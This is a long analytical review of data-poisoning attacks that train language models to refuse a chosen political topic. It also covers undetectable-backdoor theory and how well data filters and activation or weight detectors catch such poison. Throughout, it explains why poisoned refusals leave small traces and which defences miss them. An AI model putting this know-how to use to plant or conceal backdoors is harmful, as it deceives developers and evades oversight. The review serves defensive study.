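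The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero if the two models behave identically on the prompt, and it grows when the altered model often gives replies that the original would almost never give. KL divergence also measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much evidence one reply from the altered model provides, on average, that it did not come from the original.

Suppose the original model refuses a harmless prompt with probability p, and an attacker wants to raise that to α. Proposition 8.1 in the SAI paper states that this costs at least

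D(α ‖ p) = α ln(α/p) + (1 − α) ln[(1 − α)/(1 − p)]

The proof sorts all possible replies into refusals and everything else. The KL divergence then splits exactly into three parts:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = D(α ‖ p) + α × KL(within refusals) + (1 − α) × KL(within other replies)

The first part comes from moving probability between the two groups. The other two come from changing the mix of replies inside each group, and neither can be negative. An attacker can make both zero by multiplying the probability of every refusal by α/p and the probability of every other reply by (1 − α)/(1 − p), which leaves only the first part.

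The same formula applies to an attacker who wants a new kind of answer, such as praise for a product. Here the starting point is q, the original probability of an answer of that kind, and the proposition adds a term for reshaping the answers:

cost of a new kind of answer = D(α ‖ q) + Δ, where Δ ≥ 0

Δ, the sum of the last two parts of the split, is positive if the attacker wants particular answers in proportions that the original model would not produce. Intuitively, training has to steer a new answer all the way through, but a refusal only at the start.

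In the extreme case, the attacker wants one exact reply every time. The model's output distribution must then shift by −ln π₀(y), which is the total training loss on that reply. The invented twenty-token refusal in the previous section, with one surprising token and nineteen predictable ones, would require a shift of 8.9 nats. A twenty-token reply in which each token had a probability of 0.1 would require 46 nats.

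### What the numbers look like

SAI reached a refusal rate of about 70% with 2% of the training data poisoned, so α = 0.7 is a realistic target. If the clean model already refuses 1% of harmless questions on the topic, the change amounts to 2.6 nats. If the attacker wants a kind of answer that the clean model gives once in a million replies, the change amounts to 9.1 nats before Δ is included.

| Starting probability | Cost of raising it to 70% (nats) | How many times likelier the reply becomes |
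|---|---|---|
| 21% | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 14 |
| 2% | 2.1 | 35 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 70 |
| 0.0001% | 9.1 | 700,000 |

If the topic makes up 0.1% of prompts and nothing else changes, the average over all traffic is 0.0026 nats for the refusal and 0.0091 for the new answer. The model's overall refusal rate would rise by about 0.07 percentage points. Harmless fine-tuning changes the wording of nearly every reply, so it would probably change the model's average output much more. A test that measures only average behaviour therefore has little chance of detecting the attack.

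On the topic itself, the refusal rate has gone from 1% to 70%, so a few questions about the right subject would expose the change. In that respect a refusal is no better hidden than a new answer, because the attacker has changed about 70% of the replies in both cases. But a single refusal is weaker evidence of poisoning than a single new answer. A refusal is 70 times as likely from the poisoned model as from the clean one, which leaves room for an innocent explanation, while the new answer is 700,000 times as likely, which is close to proof. Three refusals in a row, however, are about 340,000 times as likely from the poisoned model, provided that the clean model's refusals are independent of each other.

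### The supporting experiment

Al Mamun and colleagues tested the idea by training adapters for Llama-2-7B on the same 100 prompts, paired in one version with a standard refusal and in the other with answers that the original model was not expected to give. They tracked the training loss and the size of the changes to the adapter's weights, and report that learning to refuse took smaller gradients (the values that determine how far training moves each weight), as the proposition predicts.

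This experiment only weakly supports the proposition. Its new answers were chosen because they were unlikely, so it starts from the case in which the proposition favours refusal. Refusals also tend to resemble each other, so a hundred of them probably contain less to learn than a hundred unfamiliar answers. That difference could produce the same result in a model that had never learned to refuse. A third adapter, trained on unfamiliar but repetitive answers, would help separate the two explanations.

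Neither adapter had to learn to treat one topic differently from another, which is the difficult part of a targeted attack. There was also no matched control, meaning a model trained in the same way on ordinary helpful answers. Such a control matters because a detector has to distinguish poisoned adapters from harmless ones, not from adapters poisoned by an attack that changes the weights more.

### Problems with the argument

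According to the proposition, a refusal leaves no larger a trace than a new kind of answer if either p is at least as large as q or Δ is greater than zero. The first condition is enough when the attacker is raising both probabilities, but the second isn't enough on its own. Suppose the clean model refuses a plain question about a party's school policy once in a million times, but is mildly critical of the party in half of its answers. Raising the refusals to 70% leaves a trace of 9.1 nats, while raising the critical answers to 70% leaves one of 0.08 nats. Even with a Δ of 0.1, the trace from the refusals is about fifty times as large. An attack that only makes a model slightly more critical of its target could therefore leave a smaller trace than one that makes it refuse.

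Δ is also less firmly established than it appears in the formula. The paper presents D(α ‖ q) + Δ as a minimum, but an attacker who will accept any answer of the right kind can keep the original mix of answers and reduce Δ to zero, as stated in the paper's proof. Δ matters only if the attacker insists on particular answers. A fair comparison would then have to add a similar term for an attacker who insists on particular refusals, such as ones that always give the same unusual excuse.

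The size of the trace therefore depends on the starting probabilities, which the experiment did not measure. Using an average refusal rate for p can be misleading because the trace grows so steeply as p falls. A clean model might refuse 1% of harmless questions on average because it nearly always refuses 1% of them and almost never refuses the rest. If it refuses each of the rest one time in a million, the attack leaves a trace of about 9 nats on nearly every question, instead of the 2.6 calculated from the average.

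Al Mamun and colleagues use the proposition to explain why, in federated learning, updates poisoned with SAI stay closer to the shared model than updates that remove its safety training. But a jailbreak, like a refusal attack, makes a model give more of the replies it can already give. Their poisoned Llama-2-7B models had an average safety score of 95 out of 100 and refused 2% of unrelated harmless prompts. If the score is the share of harmful prompts that received a safe reply, these models still gave unsafe replies to about 5%. Starting from those rates, a jailbreak requires a change of 1.5 nats and a refusal attack 2.1. The untouched Llama-2-7B-Chat model in *BackdoorLLM* complied with 21% of harmful requests, and starting from that rate a jailbreak would require only 0.55 nats. The proposition therefore gives no general reason to expect refusal attacks to require a smaller change than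 jailbreaks. These figures don't show that jailbreaks require the smaller change, because they come from different models and prompts.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out what a model needs in order to refuse selectively. A model that refuses questions about Democrats but answers the same questions about Republicans has to represent the difference between them and connect it to refusal. This may require little change, since pretrained models can already tell the two parties apart.

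The largest gap in the argument is that KL divergence between replies limits what a tester can learn from replies, but does not directly constrain the weights or activations that some detectors examine. Two models with very different weights can give identical replies, and a tiny change to the right weights can alter many replies. PEFTGuard or activation clustering could therefore detect a small change in replies if it left weights or activations unlike those of clean models, or miss a large one if its effect on them resembled that of ordinary fine-tuning. Al Mamun and colleagues' proposition explains well why tests that average over all of a model's replies fail, but it is only a hypothesis about why the other defences fail.

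### Backdoors that provably escape detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to make a much stronger claim about a different sort of hidden behaviour. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves the loan. Without the key, the bank cannot tell the model from one trained honestly.

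They prove two versions of this, which differ in what the bank can see. In the black-box version, the bank can only send applications to the model and look at the decisions. The backdoored model checks for a valid digital signature, the tool software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. Forging a signature is computationally infeasible, so nobody without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This works for any classifier, and an attacker can also make the backdoor survive further training.

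In the white-box version, the bank also has the weights and the training data. This is a stricter standard because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, a white-box tester can run every check a black-box tester can, and others. The proofs here cover only two simple kinds of network, each with one layer of randomly chosen features. The company trains honestly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To detect the tampering, the bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The problem concerns lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for one kind of network, and for the other it is Sparse PCA (finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of high-dimensional noise).

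Later work extends the white-box result to more realistic models:

- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, cover pretrained image classifiers, including modern ones, and again rely on Sparse PCA. Their attacker edits the weights directly. On CIFAR-10 the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, at a cost of 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. Across all their tests, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over clean models, where zero is guessing.
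- Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that some backdoors remain hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power, apart from a small margin of error. The network's first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The key lets its owner find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output.
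- *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this as far from practical, and point out that even the honest models in the proof have to contain scrambled programs.

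Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues that the 2022 lattice-based construction also has a flaw. Someone without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work better than the attacker's, so an undetectable backdoor may give its owner no special power.

### Why a refused topic is different

These proofs depend on a secret that testers cannot guess. Practically nobody would trigger a signature-based backdoor by accident, and Goldwasser and colleagues note that backdoored inputs must make up a vanishing share of normal data. A targeted refusal is useful to the attacker only if ordinary users trigger it. Anyone who asks about the party's plans for schools will probably find an input on which the clean and poisoned models differ, so the attack fails the definition of undetectability even when testers have only black-box access. If 0.1% of prompts concern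 the topic, a tester who samples 1,000 prompts from real traffic will see it about once.

The proofs would apply more naturally to a refusal triggered by a secret phrase. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate case, in which a tax authority buys a model that secretly flags everyone on a blacklist. An auditor without the list would need to try an enormous number of names, but this is still much easier than forging a signature, because an auditor with a register of taxpayers could in principle try them all. The narrower the refused topic, the closer an attack comes to this case.

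Some other impossibility results do not need a secret key, but they assume the defender has no idea what the model should do. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that, unless the data is very simple, every detector does no better than guessing against some attack. This holds even if the detector has the training set and knows exactly what clean data looks like.

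The result changes if the detector also knows what the poison looks like. With N training examples and a poisoned share γ, their lower limit on the error rate becomes

error ≥ ½ − ½ γN × TV

TV is the total variation distance between clean and poisoned examples, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. With about twenty poisoned examples, as in the narrow version of SAI, the limit falls to zero once TV reaches 0.05, so the theorem no longer rules out accurate detection, though it doesn't guarantee it. But an auditor who asks whether a model refuses harmless questions about politics has already greatly narrowed the range of possible attacks, and Pichler and colleagues say that detection can succeed in specific scenarios.

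*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who sees one input at a time and must decide whether it is the trigger. The attacker starts with an original yes-or-no function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and must change the function's output on that trigger while changing it on no more than a share ε of all inputs. A defender with unlimited computing power can reliably tell the trigger from other inputs only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible combination. If the functions are general programs of reasonable size, an attacker can use obfuscation to defeat any efficient defender, even when changing the output on only a single input.

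A language model has billions of weights and presumably a huge VC dimension, and a topic is a fairly large share of inputs. The positive half of the result therefore offers no protection against targeted refusals, particularly since the attacker in that case chooses the topic. The negative half isn't decisive either, because the defender in this game has the suspect function and examples of what it does, but no independent knowledge of the right outputs. A person testing a chatbot does have such knowledge, for example that it should answer a question about school policy.

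### Limits on what poisoned data can hide

The cryptographic backdoors enter a model through its weights or random numbers, while an attacker who can only poison training data has fewer options. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that data poisoning would usually be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures. That evidence came from image classifiers, and the reasons to doubt that spectral signatures work on refusals apply here too.

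*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general argument. It applies when the attacker's rule, such as "refuse if the question is about Democrats", influences training only through the labels on the examples. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those labels, so a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. Making the rule too complicated for this defender to learn would also prevent the attacker from training it into the model.

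Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers as prompts. In one test, the model had to give a fixed reply whenever the number in one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggering examples, the attackers' models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. In the other test, the rule combined all sixteen numbers using secret weights. The attackers' models mostly memorised their training lists, but neither they nor the defenders' reconstructions did better than chance on new lists.

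A language model can easily learn to refuse questions by topic, so a defender with representative examples of refused and answered questions could probably reconstruct the rule. The theorem assumes the defender has those examples. It also concerns reconstructing a rule, which is a different problem from detecting that a model has one. It does not cover adapters whose weights were edited by hand before upload, though SAI's centrally trained adapters learned from poisoned examples instead.

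For some simpler tasks, a defender may not need to find the rule. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) show how to remove backdoors without detecting them. In one example, a calculator program gives wrong answers to 15% of sums. The user can break each sum into random sums, combine the results, repeat this many times and take the most common answer, which removes most of the errors wherever they are. The proofs require the correct outputs to lie close to certain well-behaved mathematical functions, such as linear ones. There is no obvious function of this kind for deciding which political questions a chatbot should answer, so a defender still has to come across the refused topic.

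## Experiments that screen the training data

A developer who holds the training data has the best chance of finding the refused topic, because each poisoned example pairs a question about it with a refusal. Only one published experiment appears to have tested an automatic filter on such examples, and the filter failed. Other researchers have screened for data meant to make a model speak admiringly of a politician or comply with harmful requests, for example, but their results only partly apply to refusals.

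### Filtering by loss

Al Mamun and colleagues tested a filter that discards high-loss examples, those hardest for a model to learn. They put 100 poisoned refusals into a training set of 10,000 and fine-tuned Llama-7B on it. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48 of the 100 poisoned examples. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50, give or take five, so the loss gave no useful information about which examples were poisoned. The filter also removed nearly 5,000 clean examples, so the poisoning rate stayed at about 1%.

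They conjecture that an aligned model has already learned to refuse, so a new refusal does not stand out as difficult. That is plausible, but the result only partly supports it. If refusals were easier to learn than ordinary answers, as they suggest, most of the poison would have had low loss and the filter would have removed far less than half of it. It removed 48%, so the refusals were about as hard to learn as everything else. Llama-7B is also an odd model for testing the conjecture, because Meta released it without safety training. It probably learned to refuse from the safety examples in the same fine-tuning set. A chat model that had already had safety training would be a better test.

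Zhao and colleagues proposed a different filter, which fine-tunes the poisoned model further and then removes the examples it has forgotten most. Al Mamun and colleagues dismiss it without testing it, arguing that SAI's refusals persist through further fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning on cricket questions removed most of those refusals, so the filter might well have found some of the poisoned examples. It would probably have flagged genuine refusals too, since further training also erodes those, and someone would then have to separate the two.

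### Poison that does not mention its target

*Phantom Transfer* is the toughest published test of data screening. Its attack trains a model to express fondness for a chosen target, which in the main experiments was Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The poisoned examples are short answers to everyday requests, filtered to remove any that refer to the target. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on this data and asked each model 50 variants of "Name your favourite...". The poisoned models often named the target, while models trained on clean data almost never did. The attack also worked on three more models, though unevenly. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Gemma-4-12B only 6%.

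The attack survived eleven data-level defences, including a control that deletes 10% of the examples at random. Two others compare word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, two use a language model as a judge, and one has a language model paraphrase every answer. Four look for outliers in a numerical representation of the text. The last is a classifier trained on poisoned examples from the attack. In the "oracle" versions, the defender knows the target and how the attack works, which no real defender would.

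The word-frequency filters and the judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. The same tools worked well on more visible poison. The basic versions caught every example of a conventional backdoor that inserts a nonsense word. An oracle judge also caught every poisoned example in a dataset about Israeli dishes, though the word-frequency filter caught none.

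This table gives the share of questions to which GPT-4.1 Mini replied with the target after training on the filtered data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency (oracle) | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge (oracle) | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
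| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure is based on 50 questions, so differences of ten points or more could be due to chance. Paraphrasing more than halved the attack's effect for three of the four targets, so *Phantom Transfer* seems too pessimistic about this model when it calls the effect of paraphrasing marginal. Paraphrasing did less on the full-sized GPT-4.1. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, even though it identified an example's source only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possibilities.

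These failures are limited evidence about targeted refusals, because most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures look for an unusual minority among clean examples. *Phantom Transfer* also ran both methods on representations from a separate sentence-encoding model, not on the activations of the model that learned from the data.

The more important difference is that SAI's training data has the topic in the question and the refusal in the answer. A judge told to look for refused questions about a political party would therefore have something to find, while the judges in *Phantom Transfer* mostly did not. Someone may find a way to teach refusals through data that never mentions the topic, but *Phantom Transfer* tested only sentiment.

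### Ordinary-looking examples

Poison can also be hard to find even when its purpose is visible. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied preference data, in which each record holds a request, two replies and a label for the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on these labels. An attacker who swaps some labels can teach the model to prefer the worse reply without writing any new replies. The attack in this study aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests, which is nearly the opposite of a refusal attack.

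The dataset had 42,537 comparisons. When the attack used a trigger phrase and targeted the most influential examples, changing about 212 of them (0.5%) was enough to produce harmful replies. Pathmanathan and colleagues then tried several anomaly filters on data with ten times as much poison:

- Spectral signatures did not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.
- Clustering the examples by their gradients spread the poison across the clusters. The few clusters that were mostly poison contained between one and five examples each.
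- Discarding the 10% of examples with the highest loss missed most of the poison in all three versions of the attack.
- Discarding low-loss examples caught about 60% of the poison in one version, but did poorly on the other two.

The last two results suggest that a defender can't know in advance whether poison will be unusually hard or unusually easy to learn, and SAI's poison was neither.

Without a trigger phrase, the attack needed about 25% of the data even when it used influential examples, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical. But their goal was harmful behaviour on every subject, so we can infer little from this figure about how many labels an attacker would need to change to make a model refuse one topic. Preference data would also help a reviewer, because if an attacker marked a refusal as better than a helpful answer, the same record would still contain the helpful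 answer for comparison.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested filters against an attacker who contributes examples on chosen topics to make the finished model reveal other people's training questions. With about 2% of a 5,140-example dataset poisoned, the best anomaly filter reached an F1 score of 0.378, and most of the poison went undetected. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned examples that are flagged), and a perfect filter scores 1. Like a poisoned refusal, each poisoned example was an ordinary exchange on an ordinary subject, so it had few unusual features for an anomaly filter to detect.

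### Words that decide the answer

A filter can also ignore whether a word looks odd and measure how much it influences the model. Afane, Satyam and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, designed a method of this kind for triggers that read naturally. They first train a small temporary classifier on a balanced sample of the suspect data. For every word t in an example x that carries the label under suspicion, they then calculate

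S(t, x) = f(x) − f(x without t)

where f is the classifier's score for that label before conversion to a probability. They average S over all the examples in which the word appears, take the words with the highest averages as possible triggers, and delete the examples with that label that contain them. The final model trains on what is left. The extra step added between 19% and 32% to training time.

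Afane and colleagues tested SCOUT on three attacks whose triggers belong in the text. In one, the name of a fictional social network made a classifier label its users psychologically healthy. In another, the word "fever" pushed a diagnosis towards hypertension. In the third, any of several terms about eyesight made a medical chatbot recommend a particular provider. They poisoned between 5% and 10% of the data. The attacks' success rates, averaged over repeated runs, covered these ranges across the models tested:

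| Attack | No defence | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 95–100% | 67–76% | 25–44% |
| Fever | 69–96% | 51–73% | 25–31% |
| Eyesight terms | 31–100% | 0–86% | 0–52% |

SCOUT was usually the best of the five defences compared, although others did slightly better on some models. The eyesight attack is the most relevant here because it uses a group of related terms, which is close to a topic, and targets models that generate text. However, those models were very small, with at most about a billion parameters, and on one of them the attack still worked about half the time despite SCOUT.

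Nobody has tried SCOUT on refusals, but the idea carries over fairly easily. A defender could label every example "refused" or "answered" and look for the words that contribute most to a refusal. If the data teaches a model to refuse questions about Democrats but answer the same questions about Republicans, "Democrats" should score very high. However, "bomb" would too, so SCOUT's final step would delete much of the genuine safety data along with the poison. Having a person review the list of words would be better, because "Democrats" would look out of place among words about weapons and drugs.

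This would work less well for a topic that people can describe in many ways, because the influence would be spread over many words. SCOUT also ignores words that appear in too few examples, so it could miss an attack that uses only about twenty examples, such as SAI's narrow attack on one party's healthcare policy.

### How much poison a filter can miss

A filter leaves N × (1 − recall) of a dataset's N poisoned examples in place. With 90% recall, it would leave 20 of 200. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the data.

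In Souly and colleagues' tests of phrase-triggered backdoors, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. A backdoor that made GPT-3.5-turbo switch to German passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size they tried. By that standard, the loss filter in the SAI test left a dangerous number in place, since it missed 52 of the 100 poisoned examples. Twenty poisoned examples left from a batch of 200 could also be enough for a narrow topic, if they were all about that topic.

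It is uncertain whether the same rule applies to refusals, because none of Souly and colleagues' attacks taught a model to refuse. *Phantom Transfer* found that its own attack depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Al Mamun and colleagues varied the poisoning rate but did not report holding the number of poisoned refusals fixed while adding clean data, so their results don't show whether the rule holds for refusals.

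False alarms also matter when so few examples are poisoned. If 20 examples in a dataset of 10,000 are poisoned, a filter with a 5% false positive rate flags about 500 clean ones. Even if it catches all 20, only one in 26 flagged examples is poisoned. Deleting everything flagged might be acceptable, but anyone who wants to know whether an attack took place would have to read the flagged examples.

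A developer who misses some poisoned examples may still weaken their effect with later training. Souly and colleagues took two GPT-3.5-turbo models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer in English when asked questions in German. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples sharply reduced the backdoor's success rate, and at least 100 brought it below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia-6.9B, an open model, similar training with 2,000 examples brought the rate almost to zero. Training on unrelated clean data worked much more slowly. In a separate experiment, removing a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests took about 100,000 harmless examples.

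The corrective training that Souly and colleagues call "simulated alignment" worked against a behaviour they already knew about. A developer using it to undo a targeted refusal would also need to know which topic the model had been trained to refuse. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse more, so there is little reason to expect it to undo a poisoned refusal.

### Checking every refusal

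The obvious countermeasure is to extract every refusal from the data and check whether the model should have answered. This looks feasible for SAI, because a simple search for stock phrases should find most of the refusals, both poisoned and genuine. SAI's poisoned replies open with phrases such as "sorry", "I apologize" or "I cannot". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) searched for stock phrases in 256 examples from the public safety dataset that supplied SAI's genuine refusals, and found that most of the refusals opened with one and then gave a reason.

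SAI's main training set would contain at most about 1,500 refused requests, which one person could read in just over four hours at ten seconds each. The narrow version would contain about 320, which would take less than an hour. A reader going through requests for explosives and stolen passwords would surely notice twenty polite questions about healthcare policy.

Larger datasets need more automation, and some of the tools already exist. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) collected refusals from public training data by starting with a few known ones, searching for similar text and having a language model confirm each match. People then labelled 8,650 of them by the reason for refusing. Nearly 4,900 of these came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, and only 120 from Alpaca, the 52,000-example set that supplied SAI's ordinary instructions.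 The study was not meant to count every refusal, but the small number from Alpaca suggests that a few hundred new refusals about a single party would stand out.

Judging refusals is harder than finding them. Many honest refusals answer harmless requests, because the model lacks the information or can't do the task, such as drawing a picture, so a reviewer can't simply flag every refusal of a harmless request. The reviewer should check whether the model had a good reason to decline, but an attacker can supply a plausible excuse, as the over-refusal attack of 2023 did. Von Recum and colleagues had four people independently label the reasons for 501 refusals, and all four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases. The researchers had picked unusually varied examples, which made the task harder than normal, but they also blame vague replies that give no clear reason. They deliberately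 did not assess whether each refusal was appropriate, which is what a reviewer looking for poisoned data would need to decide.

Some topics have no agreed answer to that question. One developer may want a chatbot to stay out of party politics, while another may consider that a fault. Comparing similar topics would help here. If the data contains refusals to questions about both parties, that may be a policy, but if 60 out of 62 questions about one party are refused and only 1 out of 58 about the other, a reviewer can see that something is wrong without having a view on politics. The comparison works only when the target has an obvious counterpart.

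An unwarranted refusal doesn't prove an attack either, because fine-tuning without any poison can also make a model refuse too much. Souly and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The original model refused 6% of them. Fine-tuning without poison raised that to 29%, and fine-tuning with their phrase-triggered poison raised it to 39%. For a developer who only wants a good model, the cause hardly matters, since a bad refusal is worth removing from the training data whether an attacker or a careless contractor wrote it.

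Evasive answers are a more serious gap. A reply that changes the subject, says something vague or tells the user to consult an expert can be as useless as a refusal without containing any of the usual phrases, so a search for apologies would miss it. A language model given both the question and the answer might catch it, but would have to process the entire dataset and would probably raise more false alarms.

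No published experiment appears to have measured how well reviewing refusals finds the poisoned ones. In the closest test, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every example in a poisoned Alpaca dataset and discarded those with low ratings, reasoning that slanted answers fit their questions badly. With 1% of the data poisoned, the filter removed most of the poisoned examples in most cases. Negative answers about Joe Biden and OpenAI fell to about the level of a clean model, but the filter only partly suppressed the attack that targeted answers about abortion.

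That is encouraging, since refusing a reasonable question is a more obvious failure than giving a slanted answer. But a judge that rates helpfulness might also mark down genuine safety refusals, so a developer would have to prompt it to assess whether each refusal was justified. Such a judge could probably find most of SAI's examples because they are so explicit. This prediction would be easy to test.

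Screening the training data doesn't help a defender who never sees it, such as someone who downloads a finished adapter or runs a federated-learning server. Such a defender has to examine the model itself.

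## Direct tests on models poisoned to refuse a topic

Al Mamun and colleagues tested several defences on models and adapters they had poisoned with SAI. One examines a model's activations, another examines an adapter's weights, and four run on the server in federated learning. These appear to be the only published tests of detectors on models trained to refuse a topic, and the detectors missed nearly all of the poison. But some of the detectors had been trained to recognise something other than refusals, so they would have had difficulty even if the refusals had left a large trace.

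### An activation classifier meets a new topic

The activation classifier comes from *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It reads the model's activations at the last token of a prompt, before the reply begins, using the layers where normal and abnormal prompts differ most. The raw version uses tens of thousands of activations per prompt for Llama-2-7B, while a lighter version only counts the active neurons in each layer.

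In their backdoor tests, Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier on 800 prompts that contained one of two trigger phrases and 800 that contained neither, then tested it on 400 new prompts. The raw version was at least 99% accurate on all four models, and the lighter version averaged between 81% and nearly 100%, depending on the model. The new prompts contained the same two phrases, so these results don't show whether the classifier can detect an unfamiliar backdoor.

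Al Mamun and colleagues gave the classifier a harder task. Of their 400 abnormal training examples, half were questions about men that a poisoned model had learned to refuse, and half contained a trigger phrase. The 400 normal examples were half ordinary instructions and half safety-training examples, so the classifier also saw requests that a model should refuse. They then tested it on a poisoned Llama-2-7B that refused questions about the Democratic Party, using 100 normal prompts and 100 that the model refused.

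| Version | Poisoning rate | Reported "accuracy" | Reported F1 | False alarms per 100 normal prompts (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 2% | 9% | 0.161 | 3 |
| Raw activations | 10% | 13% | 0.228 | 1 |
| Neuron counts | 2% | 5% | 0.094 | 1 |
| Neuron counts | 10% | 8% | 0.136 | 10 |

On phrase-triggered attacks, the same column of results runs from 98% to 100%.

Accuracy normally means the share of all prompts, clean and poisoned, that a classifier gets right. An accuracy of 9% would be absurdly low, because a defender could reverse every verdict and be right 91% of the time. The F1 scores suggest that the column really contains recall. If the classifier flags c of the 100 poisoned prompts and f of the 100 normal ones, then

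F1 = 2c / (c + f + 100)

With c = 9 and no false alarms, F1 would be 18/109, or 0.165. With three false alarms, it is 18/112, or 0.161, which matches the reported figure. The other three rows also match to three decimal places with a whole number of false alarms, shown in the last column of the table. If the percentages were accuracies on 200 prompts, none would be compatible with the F1 score beside it. Zhou and colleagues use "accuracy" in a similar way in their jailbreak tests, where they report it separately for each set of attack prompts.

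The classifier missed between 87% and 95% of the targeted refusals, though its predictions were not simply reversed. Across both poisoning rates, the raw version flagged 22 of 200 refused prompts and 4 of 200 normal ones. That gap is too large to be chance, but it may only be because questions about Democrats look a little more like questions about men than ordinary instructions do. The lighter version flagged 13 refused prompts and 11 normal ones, which is no better than guessing.

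### Why the classifier failed

All of the abnormal training examples either concerned men or contained the trigger phrase, so a classifier could separate them from the normal examples without learning anything about unwarranted refusals. With tens of thousands of numbers per prompt and only 800 prompts, it could easily learn to recognise questions about men, which would not help it flag a question about Democrats.

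Al Mamun and colleagues give much the same explanation, that the defender does not know which topic the attacker chose. This differs from their theoretical argument, in which refusals are hard to detect because they change the model so little. Testing the classifier on new refusals about men, a topic it had trained on, would have helped to separate the two explanations. If it had detected them, the trace would be clear but specific to each topic, whereas if it had missed those too, the trace might be faint.

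The comparison with phrase-triggered attacks is also uneven, because one of the two test phrases was in the training examples, whereas the topic in the SAI test was new. The classifier detected the other phrase almost perfectly too, although the description of the training set does not mention that phrase. If a single classifier produced all of these results, it generalised to a new phrase but not to a new topic, which would be good evidence that topics are harder to detect. But Al Mamun and colleagues do not make clear whether they trained a separate classifier for each attack.

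A fairer version would train the classifier on refusals about many topics, paired with answers to similar questions, and hold out one topic for testing. The classifier might then learn features that unwarranted refusals share and proper refusals lack, if any exist.

### A direction that separates the refused prompts

Another analysis in the same paper suggests that the model's activations contain the information. The activations at one layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Al Mamun and colleagues follow a 2024 method from Arditi and colleagues, who found that in many chat models a single direction in this space can switch refusal on or off. Hildebrandt and colleagues later found that refusal involves several dimensions and varies between models and layers.

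Al Mamun and colleagues ran a poisoned Llama-2-7B on 100 questions about the Democratic Party, which it refused, and 100 questions about other topics, which it answered. At each layer they subtracted one average from the other:

r = (average activations on refused prompts) − (average activations on answered prompts)

They kept the direction that distinguished the two sets most consistently and measured its cosine similarity with each prompt's activations. The similarity was high for questions about Democrats and much lower for the rest. They conclude that the attack creates a new refusal direction for the targeted topic.

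That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. They calculated the direction from the same prompts that they then used to test it, and in a space this large, some separation is guaranteed. Suppose each prompt produced 4,096 random numbers instead of real activations. With n prompts in each group and d numbers per prompt, the two groups would still lie apart along r by about

√(2d/n) standard deviations

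For d = 4,096 and n = 100, the separation is about nine standard deviations, which looks perfect but would vanish on new prompts. Real activations are far from random, so the effect here is probably smaller, but only testing on new prompts would show how much of the separation is real.

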